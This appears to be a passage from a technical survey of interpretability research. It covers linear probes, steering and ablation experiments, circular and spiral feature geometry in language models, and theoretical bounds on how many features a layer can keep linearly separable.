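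Lee and colleagues consider the peak in the middle layers an open problem, partly because existing theory predicts linear structure in the last layer. Next-token training encourages such structure there, but the proofs don't cover earlier layers. The middle-layer peak and the last-layer structure may involve different features. Studies of the last layer have found linear structure for gender, plurality and translation between languages, all of which directly change which word comes next. Many of the features that peak in the middle affect the next word less directly. Researchers could test this explanation by probing the same layers for features that differ in how strongly they determine the next token. If it is right, separability should decline least towards the output for the features that determine the next token most strongly.

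## Readable by a linear probe, stored along a direction, and used by the network

A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network stores a concept along a direction, or that the concept influences what the network does.

### Three claims that come apart

Let z be 1 if the input has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let h be the representation. The feature is

- linearly decodable if a linear probe w·h + b predicts z accurately on new inputs,
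- stored along a direction if h = r + zv, where v is a fixed vector and r doesn't depend on z,
- causally used if changing how h encodes z changes the network's output as a real change in z would.

In the small layers below, n is a number between 0 and 10 that has nothing to do with z.

| Layer's output | Next layer computes | Decodable? | Stored along a direction? | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
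| (z + n, n) | first unit minus second | yes | yes | yes |
| (z, n) | second unit | yes | yes | no |
| z + n, in a single unit | the same number | barely | yes | yes |
| (z, 3z) in some contexts, (z, 10 − 3z) in others | first unit | yes | no | yes |

The single unit stores z, but if n is uniformly distributed, no threshold on z + n predicts z correctly more than 55% of the time. In the last row, the feature moves the representation by (1, 3) in one context and (1, −3) in another, so no fixed v describes the change, although the first unit equals z.

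A network can also use information from a layer where no linear probe can read it, as the XOR network does with its raw inputs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the representations of the patches that contain objects changes the predicted count, but probes cannot read the exact count from those patches. Probes can read the exact count from the summary token, but replacing that token's representation has no effect until the final layers.

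Even when all three claims hold, the best probe can point in a different direction from the stored feature. In the layer (z + n, n), the presence of feature z adds v = (1, 0). A probe along v computes z + n and does badly. The best probe, w = (1, −1), is 45° from v. It cancels n and gives exactly z. Adding v to the representation changes only z, while adding w also lowers n by 1.

### Interventions

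Researchers test whether a network uses a feature by changing the representation partway through a computation and observing the output. There are three common ways to do this.

Adding a direction v to a representation h replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In language models this is called steering. A common choice of v is the mean difference, the average representation of examples with the feature minus the average for examples without it.

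*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe relies on and measures how the output changes. Removing a direction usually means replacing h with h − (u·h)u, where u has length 1. The choice of u matters here too. Removing (1, 0) from (z + n, n) leaves (0, n), so the next layer computes −n, which is wrong for reasons unrelated to z. Removing only z requires both w and v: h − (w·h)v = (n, n).

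Swapping a component, or activation patching, takes the component from a second input that differs in the feature:

h_new = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u

If the output shifts to what the second input's feature implies, that component was enough to produce the change.

Interventions can mislead. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a direction reliably changed the language in which models wrote, but removing it did not completely erase language identity, probably because the models also encode the language elsewhere. A network may therefore still use a feature even if removing a direction for it has little effect. Adding a direction can also have an effect even if the direction isn't special, so the effect is informative only when compared with that of random directions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) steered three language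 models towards admitting that they did not know an answer. On questions where the models had been wrong and inconsistent, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions, at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text equally, raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points.

### Forms of the linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks store features along directions. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by the end of 2025, and found that its meaning varies between papers.

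The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks store all their features along directions. Several counterexamples refute it. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is only that networks store some features along directions.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a causal form of the linear representation hypothesis, which starts from pairs of words that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". They ask whether the differences within each pair lie in a shared subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. Veitch (2023) points out in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* that there is no obvious reason why a concept with one of these properties should have the others.

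Their solution is to measure angles differently. The vectors v and w in the layer (z + n, n) differ only because of the coordinates. If we describe the same layer by h₁ − h₂ and h₂, which equal z and n, both vectors become (1, 0). Veitch and his colleagues look for an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, as sex and language can. Under such an inner product, the probe and the steering vector coincide. But their proof covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues also cite later work showing that perpendicular concepts are weak evidence, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions.

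Lee and colleagues mainly criticize the weak form, which nobody can refute. If a feature doesn't lie along a direction, a defender can reply that the claim covers only some features. Supporting examples don't add up to a general result either, because studies of the same feature may test different things. For gender, one study may test whether a vector turns "king" into "queen", and another may test for gender bias in sentences about nurses. A result for one model also may not hold for another.

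They propose that every claim name a model M, a location l in it, a feature f and a distribution of inputs D. The feature is linearly represented there if some W and b satisfy

E[loss(W h(x) + b, f(x))] ≤ ε

where E is the average over inputs x from D, and ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. A separate claim about use names an intervention and says how the output should change. This makes each claim testable, but the first part of the definition only requires linear decodability. The last layer in the table would satisfy it, although the feature has no fixed direction there. A claim about storage needs its own test, such as whether the feature shifts the representation by the same vector in different contexts.

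Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that even a fully specified claim leaves open which representations count as the same. In a ReLU layer, we can multiply everything a unit receives by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, and the network still computes the same function. If we do this to the first unit of (z + n, n), the storage vector changes from (1, 0) to (10, 0) and the probe changes from (1, −1) to (0.1, −1), so the angle between them grows from 45° to 84°. Linear separability is preserved here, as it is under every invertible linear map. Perpendicularity between two directions is preserved only under rotations and uniform rescaling, and the length of a push changes even under uniform rescaling.

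These are therefore different hypotheses, and some studies switch between them. Yao and colleagues give the example of a well-known study of refusal in language models, which adds a mean difference vector with its length intact, separately removes that vector's direction regardless of length, and presents both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept that a trained network has particular weights, so its angles are facts about that network, but anyone who wants to generalise has to show that the angles stay the same across training runs.

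### Othello and the choice of labels

A small model trained on the board game Othello shows how much a probe's result can depend on the choice of labels. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million sequences of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares, not the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, to test whether the model tracked the board.

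Linear probes were only 77% to 80% accurate, compared with 71% to 73% on an untrained copy of the model. Probes with a hidden layer reached 98.3%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model using the labels "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black and white. Linear probes for these labels reached 90.9% accuracy in the first column of their table and 99% or more from the fifth. For black and white, they reported 62.2% in the first column and about 75% in the others. Later papers take their range of 62% to 75% from these figures, which are somewhat lower than Li and colleagues' own. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found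 almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours".

The two labellings differ by an XOR. A piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so its colour depends on the combination of two features. A direction for "mine" points towards black on one move and towards white on the next, so the two cancel over a whole game. This explains the 75%, because about half the squares are empty on average, and a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about that much. This XOR was not linearly decodable, unlike the XORs in Marks's experiment with "Alice" and "not".

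Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. They took 1,000 positions, chose a square in each, and added the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer to flip the piece on it. This reduced the average number of errors in the model's predictions, judged by the legal moves on the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a piece reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02. There is therefore good evidence that this feature can be read by a probe and changed along a direction, and that the model uses it. The model may also have another way to find legal moves, since in the second half of a game it often settled on them in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly.

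A failed probe therefore shows only that its labels are not linearly decodable at that layer. The network may still have the information, and may even store it linearly under different labels. Nanda and colleagues call the mistake of probing for black and white pieces "projecting our preconceptions". Those labels seem natural to a person watching the game, but legal moves depend on which pieces belong to the player whose turn it is.

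This lesson could also make the weak form even harder to refute, because a researcher can keep relabelling until a linear probe succeeds. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a unit that stores the square of a distance, which can be called either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. In the Othello case, the evidence for the new labels was that they predicted what would happen when the researchers edited the board.

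### Similar outputs without the same separable concepts

If two models assign exactly the same probability to every label for every input, the same concepts are linearly separable in their last layers, provided that their representations have the same dimension and the models have enough labels to span it. This follows from a theorem that, under these conditions, an invertible linear map turns one model's last-layer representations into the other's.

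*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose outputs are close but not identical. It proves that their representations are similar up to a linear map if the logit distance, which compares the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, is small. A small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of closeness, gives no useful guarantee because it weights each discrepancy by the label's probability. If one model gives a label a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, this adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence, but the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 6.9, which the logit distance does register. Even if no probability is below one in a thousand, the paper's bound allows the squared logit distance to be about 190,000 times the KL divergence.

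One experiment used artificial bird images with 33 species and 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. A teacher network learned both the species and the attributes. Student networks then learned to match only the teacher's output for species, and probes tested each network for the attributes.

| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
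| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained on logits | 92% | 72% to 75% |

Guessing would score about 3% on the attributes. The student trained on KL divergence named species slightly better than its teacher, but almost nothing about the attributes was linearly decodable from its last layer. Naming species therefore didn't require the attributes to be linearly separable, as they were in the teacher, and good performance on a task doesn't imply that a related concept is separable.

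The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the measure, because the students trained on logits ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence too. The representations also had only ten dimensions, and Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried language models.

### When steering fails

Many people take a direction from a probe and use it to steer. Sadeghi and Becker tested how well this works for truthfulness and sentiment. They built a family of directions

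w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how examples vary within each class. A small λ discounts directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot, which makes a good probe. A very large λ gives the mean difference itself. For the layer (z + n, n), the family runs from (1, −1) to (1, 0).

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was closer to the first end and the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference. The best probes scored a random example with the concept higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. But for truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference when both disturbed neutral text equally. For sentiment, it steered about as well. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. These results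 concern directions from this formula, and probes trained in other ways might behave differently.

Other recent work also finds a gap between what a probe can read and what controls a model's output. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, steering along the direction that best separated the cases worked poorly and caused refusals and repetition. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found that a probe could read from the model Gemma whether a past gain or loss had been realised, even on new kinds of prompts, but pushing along that signal's direction did not reliably change the model's risky choices. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's representations into many features and found little overlap between those a truthfulness probe weighted most and those the model's output was most sensitive to. Removing the shared features flipped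 the output much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why one direction can work in some contexts and fail in others. They measure a concept by the total probability q of the words that express it. For a small push, the change in q is approximately a product of three factors:

- Capacity is how much the push changes the next-token scores at all. Models are sensitive to few directions at a time, typically about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream, and these vary with the context.
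- Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.5 when q is one half but only 0.01 when q is one in ten thousand, so a push can do little for words that make no sense in the context.
- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the scores and the concept's words. It can be negative.

Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The effect also depends on where in the prompt the steering is applied. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", steering towards green had 3.2 times as much effect at the word "green" as at the end, where the model was more sensitive but the steering was badly aligned.

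Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. Ordinary probes evidently relied partly on directions that predict the concept but hardly affect the output.

Steering can also fail because the feature has no single direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards 36 behaviours, such as preferring immediate rewards, by adding mean differences. For some behaviours, this had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. Steering worked more reliably when the individual differences behind the average pointed in similar directions, as we would expect if the model stores the behaviour along a direction. It also worked better when the two classes were further apart along the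 steering vector. Separation therefore helps somewhat to predict whether steering will work, but the evidence is a correlation across behaviours in one model.

Steering can fail for several reasons, so a failed attempt doesn't show that a network ignores the concept. A successful probe doesn't settle whether the network uses it either. If a probe separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, this supports only the claim that truth is linearly decodable at that layer, for statements like those in the test. To show that truth is stored along a direction, researchers would have to find that the same shift separates true from false statements across contexts. To show that the network uses that direction, they would have to change the component along it and see the model's answers change accordingly, with a larger effect than equally disruptive random changes.

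## Features stored on circles, spirals and shells

A feature such as sentiment can plausibly grow stronger or weaker along one direction, but the days of the week repeat after seven steps. If adding a fixed vector v always turned one day's representation into the next day's, seven steps would add 7v. Those steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so v would have to be zero. Language models represent the days on a circle, and researchers have found other features encoded by position on a curve or by magnitude. These features are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but most of them don't prevent a hyperplane from separating the concepts people care about.

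### Days and months on circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each representation as a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder needs many similar directions to cover a circle, so they grouped directions at small angles to one another and examined what each group rebuilt. In both models, they found the seven days in calendar order around one circle and the twelve months around another. Alexander Modell and colleagues also reported circles for these concepts in 2025.

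To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral solved 31 of the 49 day problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, while Llama solved 29 and 143. They then replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day or month, and set the rest of the representation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole representation from a prompt about the other day or month. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle of days, the angle determined which day the model calculated from. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 day problems despite having the circle, so having the circle isn't enough for a model to calculate with days.

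### Which groups of days a hyperplane can separate

Seven points spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 can represent the days of the week. Along the direction that points at Monday, Monday scores 1 and the other days score at most cos(360°/7), or about 0.62. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the other six, and the same threshold works for every other day along its own direction.

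A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so if the days of the week lie in order around a circle, the days on each side of the line are consecutive. A line can therefore separate Saturday and Sunday, or any other run of consecutive days, from the rest, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days. By Cover's formula, 44 of the 128 ways to divide the days between two labels are linearly separable in the plane, as are 134 of the 4,096 ways for months arranged on a circle.

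A hyperplane can't separate alternate months (January, March, May and so on) from the others on the circle, for the same reason it can't separate even digits from odd ones on the ten-sided polygon. One extra coordinate, with the value 1 for these six months and −1 for the others, would separate them. A second circle that the months go round twice would let a hyperplane separate some other groups, such as spring and autumn from summer and winter, where each group is two separate runs of months.

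The circle therefore shows that a feature need not be stored along one direction, but each day can still be linearly separated from the others. No straight line in the plane of the circle can separate alternate months from the rest. The full representation has thousands of other dimensions, though, and a hyperplane there can split twelve points in general position into any two groups.

These calculations apply to each day's average representation. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined individual representations from web text in Llama 3.1 8B. In the plane of the circle, each day's representations typically lay about 0.65 radii from their average, while the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. A line between two neighbouring days in this plane would put many representations on the wrong side. But most of the scatter came from the preceding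 text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii and revealed seven distinct clusters.

### What models do with the circle

If the circle represents time continuously, points between Monday and Tuesday should represent times between the two days. Engels and colleagues found some support for this: the phrase "very late on Monday" shifted the representation towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's representation from one day to another in small steps. The model's answer passed through the days in order when they followed a smooth curve through each day's average representation, but probability jumped between days that are not neighbours when they followed a straight line across the inside of the circle.

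Gupta and colleagues argue that the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, which happen to lie in a circle. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed the representation at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues changed it at layer 2 instead, equal steps around the circle had little effect near each day and a large effect between days. Explicit clock times moved the representation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

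Prompts that left the answer undecided between two days didn't fill the gaps either. Their representations usually stayed near the angle of one of the days and moved towards the centre. Gupta and colleagues point out that days are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. The scores for the weekday names account for only part of the step pattern.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by rotating six places around a circle of months. When they copied the relevant part of the representation from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The model combined the two inputs at layer 18, but probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position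 until layers 22 to 25.

This is consistent with the result of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day or month at the point where the prompt names it. Their experiment shows that a model can read its input from a circle, but it doesn't show that the model calculates by moving around that circle.

### Numbers on a spiral

Llama's addition uses circles too, but with periods that suit decimal numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the representation of a number a as a linear function of

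a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, this would be a spiral that rises steadily and goes round once every T numbers. With four periods, the number's representation goes round four circles at different speeds as the number increases.

To test this description, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the representation of the first number in a GPT-J prompt with the fitted spiral's value for another number. This raised the score of the answer for the new number by 7.21, while substituting the model's actual representation of that number raised it by 8.34. A fit that used powers of the number instead of circles raised it by only 3.09. Removing the spiral's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole representation. The spiral described the representation less completely for some other tasks, including integer division, where a general-purpose summary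 of the same size did better.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles, as on a clock. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, which is the same position as 72°. This is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. Feucht and colleagues later came closer in Llama, where they found 28 units at layer 18 that divide into groups, one for each period. The units in a group together produce a vector whose angle gives the sum. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

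The spiral's extra dimensions make more groups of numbers linearly separable. No line separates even numbers from odd ones on the circle with period 10 alone. But cos(2πa/2) is 1 when a is even and −1 when a is odd, so the coordinate with period 2 separates them. The steadily rising coordinate also separates large numbers from small ones.

Within the spiral, a hyperplane cannot separate most arbitrary sets of numbers from the rest. The spiral has only eight dimensions for whole numbers, because sin(2πa/2) is zero whenever a is whole. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane in eight dimensions can produce fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of the possible labellings of a hundred points. The spiral supports the distinctions that decimal addition needs, but any others would require other dimensions or further computation.

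### A curve for the position of a car

A network can also use a curve to store a feature that doesn't repeat in a cycle, such as an object's position. Wurgaft and colleagues, working with the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a small network on mountain car, a simulation in which a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley. The network learned to predict the next image from the current image and an action. Its encoder turned each image into a vector of 64 numbers, and these vectors formed a curve on which neighbouring points corresponded to neighbouring positions of the car.

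The researchers then moved the encoder's vector from one position to another in 20 steps and looked at the predicted images. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Along a straight line, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* attributes this to large voids in the space, where the network can't produce sensible output. The images are better evidence than the accompanying measurements of the car's position. Those came from distances between the encoder's vector and its average for each position, so they partly reflect the curve's shape by construction.

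Garbled output on a straight path doesn't show that positions are linearly inseparable. Suppose the positions lie along a semicircle of radius 1. A linear probe can separate the left half from the right half without error, using a vertical line through the middle. But the straight path between the two ends passes through the centre of the circle, which is at distance 1 from every point on the curve. The network has never had to handle a vector like that, so its output there may be garbled.

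The experiment therefore shows that adding more of one vector does not always move the car steadily. Whether a hyperplane can separate particular ranges of position depends on how the curve bends in its 64 dimensions. The curve nearly closes on itself because the encoder produces similar vectors for images of the car at the left wall and at the goal.

### Shells and codes based on magnitude

No hyperplane can separate classes that lie on concentric shells around the origin, because the outer class surrounds the inner one, as the ring surrounds the disc.

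A network that encodes position by magnitude can produce this arrangement. Suppose it stores a symbol in first place as a vector e and the same symbol in second place as 0.4e. If the first-place vectors surround the origin, their convex hull contains every 0.4e, because each one lies between the origin and e. No linear classifier can then separate the first-place vectors from the second-place ones.

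Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code of this kind in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single vector. They trained the networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, chosen from 30. Networks with 48 or 64 units scaled each symbol's vector by a magnitude that depended on its position, then added the scaled vectors together. The researchers call this an onion representation.

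A sequence of two symbols, each +1 or −1, shows why it is hard to read. Let the network store them as

h = s₁ + 0.4s₂

The four possible values of h are −1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.4. The sign of h gives the first symbol. The second symbol at these values is, in order, −1, +1, −1 and +1, so no threshold on h can separate its two values. But once the network has produced the first symbol, it can subtract s₁, which leaves 0.4s₂, whose sign gives the second symbol. An extra coordinate that holds s₁ would also make the second symbol linearly separable, because s₂ = (h − s₁)/0.4 is linear in h and s₁.

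The small networks decode their sequences by removing one symbol at a time. Linear probes on the final vector had an accuracy of 1%, and probes with a hidden layer reached 2% to 4%. A probe that removed symbols one by one reached 92% for networks with 48 units and 97% for those with 64. Later computation can therefore read the code, but only in several sequential steps.

Each day on the circle is easy to separate, but no fixed vector means "one day later". The onion has the opposite problem. Replacing one symbol with another at a given position means adding the same vector whatever the other symbols are, and Csordás and colleagues made such replacements successfully 83% to 87% of the time. By the definition in the previous section, each symbol is stored along a direction, but a linear probe can't read the symbols stored at small magnitudes because the larger ones obscure them.

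Small networks are more likely to learn this code, but they don't have to. Networks with 512 or more units stored each position in its own subspace, which linear probes read with at least 97% accuracy. When networks with 64 units had to repeat the sequence without receiving their previous outputs as input, which rules out peeling, linear probes reached 89% accuracy.

### What would refute the claim of linearity

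A circle lies within a two-dimensional linear subspace, so defenders of linear structure can still count circular features as linear. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a small subspace, and call them non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. In their revised hypothesis, a representation is still a sum of components, but each component can have several dimensions. Christopher Olah, who helped to popularise the linear representation hypothesis, also sees no necessary conflict between linear representations and curved manifolds. According to Csordás and colleagues, he thinks the important part of the hypothesis is that features correspond to directions, not that each has only one dimension.

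Any seven points fit into a six-dimensional space, so this reply needs a qualification. Saying that the days lie in a linear subspace is informative only if the subspace is small and its contents are added to the rest of the representation. There is good evidence of this for the days, since the preceding text moved all seven by nearly the same vector and largely preserved their arrangement.

The different claims therefore fail under different conditions:

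| Claim | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature lies along one direction | A feature whose values need more than one dimension | Days and months refute it |
| Every feature has its own small subspace | A feature that no such subspace isolates | Small recurrent networks refute it |
| Two given classes are linearly separable at a layer | Convex hulls that meet in the full space, not just in a chosen plane | Depends on the classes and the layer |
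| Points between the stored values are meaningful | Intermediate inputs that don't land there, or movement there without the expected effect | Probably false for days |

None of this contradicts the weak form, that some features lie along directions. The second claim matters most for research, because most methods for finding and changing features assume it. Olah wrote that if representations turn out not to be linear in his sense, "it's back to the drawing board". The clearest counterexample so far comes from small networks on an artificial task. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that large language models could develop similar codes, because these models must fit very many features into comparatively few dimensions.

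## How many concepts one layer can keep separable at once

A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and a model that can discuss tax law, football and organic chemistry probably needs far more features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the hypothesis that networks rely on superposition, which means they store more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. Mathematicians have since worked out how many features a layer can store this way while linear probes can still separate them.

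### Superposition and interference

Suppose a layer stores five features along directions spread evenly over a plane, 72° apart, and the probe for each feature points the same way as the feature. Switching on one feature at strength 1 then causes interference, which is an unwanted change in the readings for the other four. The readings change by 0.31 for its two neighbours and by −0.81 for the other two.

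Interference ruins the readings in a plane, but it can be very small in many dimensions. Random vectors whose d entries are each +1/√d or −1/√d have length 1, and the dot product of two of them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. A standard probability bound guarantees that about 28,000 such vectors can have all their pairwise dot products below 0.1. Doubling the dimension squares that number, to almost 800 million.

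Superposition works best for rare features, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains. If two independent features each occur in a fraction p of inputs, they occur together in only p². At p = 0.001, storing each feature is useful on one input in a thousand, but the two occur together on only one in a million. When only one is present, the probe for the other gives a small false reading, which a threshold can remove.

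A unit that responds to several unrelated features is not enough to show superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of two perpendicular features rotated by 45°. Both units then respond to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are still perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models.

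### The cost of storing and reading features linearly

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider m features with strengths z₁, …, z_m between −1 and 1, of which at most k are nonzero for any input. The layer stores them along directions:

h = z₁a₁ + … + z_m a_m

A linear probe bᵢ for feature i computes bᵢ·h, which equals zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) plus an interference term zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) for every other active feature j. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions the layer needs for every probe's output to be within ε of the correct strength zᵢ, whichever k features are active.

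If the decoder can be nonlinear, a constant multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals from few measurements. The decoder picks the list of strengths with the smallest total among all those that could have produced h. With exact arithmetic, a brute-force search can work with only 2k dimensions, but a decoder that has to tolerate small errors needs a constant multiple of k log(m/k).

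Linear probes need more. A dimension of order k² log m is enough for them, and at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

The proof that k² log m is enough uses the random vectors described above both to store the features and to probe for them. If every dot product between two different vectors is below ε/k, then k active features contribute less than k · ε/k = ε to any reading. Making all the dot products this small takes a dimension of order (k²/ε²) log m.

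The proof of the lower bound starts from the table of all dot products bᵢ·aⱼ, which has rank at most d and diagonal entries close to 1. Noga Alon proved in 2003 that such a table must have high rank if all its other entries are small. So if d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result in graph theory, then implies that there are so many such pairs that some probe picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift the reading in the same direction. An input that contains exactly k features from that group therefore shifts the reading by more than ε, although the probe's own feature is absent.

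The table below evaluates the three formulas with natural logarithms and every constant factor set to 1.

| Features m | Active at once k | Nonlinear decoder, enough: k log(m/k) | Linear probes, necessary: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | Linear probes, enough: k² log m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,072 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1,612 | 35,000 | 207,233 |

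Only the scaling of these figures is meaningful, because their absolute values depend on the constants used. With the constants from the proof and ε = ½, for example, the 1,382 in the first row becomes about 22,000. Increasing the number of features a thousandfold adds little to the required dimension. Increasing the number of active features tenfold multiplies it by about 9 for a nonlinear decoder and by 44 to 100 for linear probes.

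These guarantees also cover the worst combination of active features, and typical combinations are much easier to separate. With random directions in 1,000 dimensions and ten active features chosen at random, the interference is usually around √(10/1000) = 0.1. A probe with a threshold of ½ would then wrongly detect an absent feature about once in three million readings.

The lower bound also applies to separability itself, where each feature is either present or absent and its probe only has to give a reading above some threshold exactly when the feature is present. Garg and colleagues prove that this still requires at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. Adding a bias and applying ReLU to the reading doesn't help, because ReLU never reverses the order of two readings.

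The theorems require each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' storage vectors, but they don't require the storage vectors to be perpendicular to one another. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ, p and q, and set aᵢ = cᵢ + λp and bᵢ = cᵢ + λq, using one set as storage vectors and the other as probes. With λ = 3, any two storage vectors are only about 26° apart and each probe is about 84° from its own feature's storage vector, but the probes still work if there are enough dimensions. If all the vectors must have length 1 and the readings must be very accurate, each probe has to point almost exactly along its feature's storage vector.

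### Sign rank, a limit for any representation

The bounds above assume that the layer adds up one fixed vector per feature, but another limit holds however the network computes its representations. It comes from a table with a row for every input and a column for every concept, containing +1 where the input has the concept and −1 where it doesn't. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (Bindua, Hatami and colleagues, 2026) defines the table's sign rank as the smallest d for which we can choose a d-dimensional vector u for each input and w for each concept so that u·w always has the same sign as the table's entry. A layer narrower than the sign rank cannot make all the concepts separable by hyperplanes through the origin. Allowing hyperplanes that miss the origin reduces the required width by at most one dimension.

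The sign rank can be tiny even when there are a great many concepts. Suppose there are a million features, numbered from 1, and exactly one is active at a time. Let the probe for feature i be (1, i, i²), and represent an input with active feature c by (½ − c², 2c, −1). Their dot product is

½ − (i − c)²

which is ½ if i = c and −½ or less otherwise. So three dimensions are enough for a million features, or for any other number. If up to k features are active, a polynomial of degree 2k does the same job in 2k + 1 dimensions, which is 21 for k = 10. Alon, Peter Frankl and Vojtěch Rödl found a construction of this kind in 1985.

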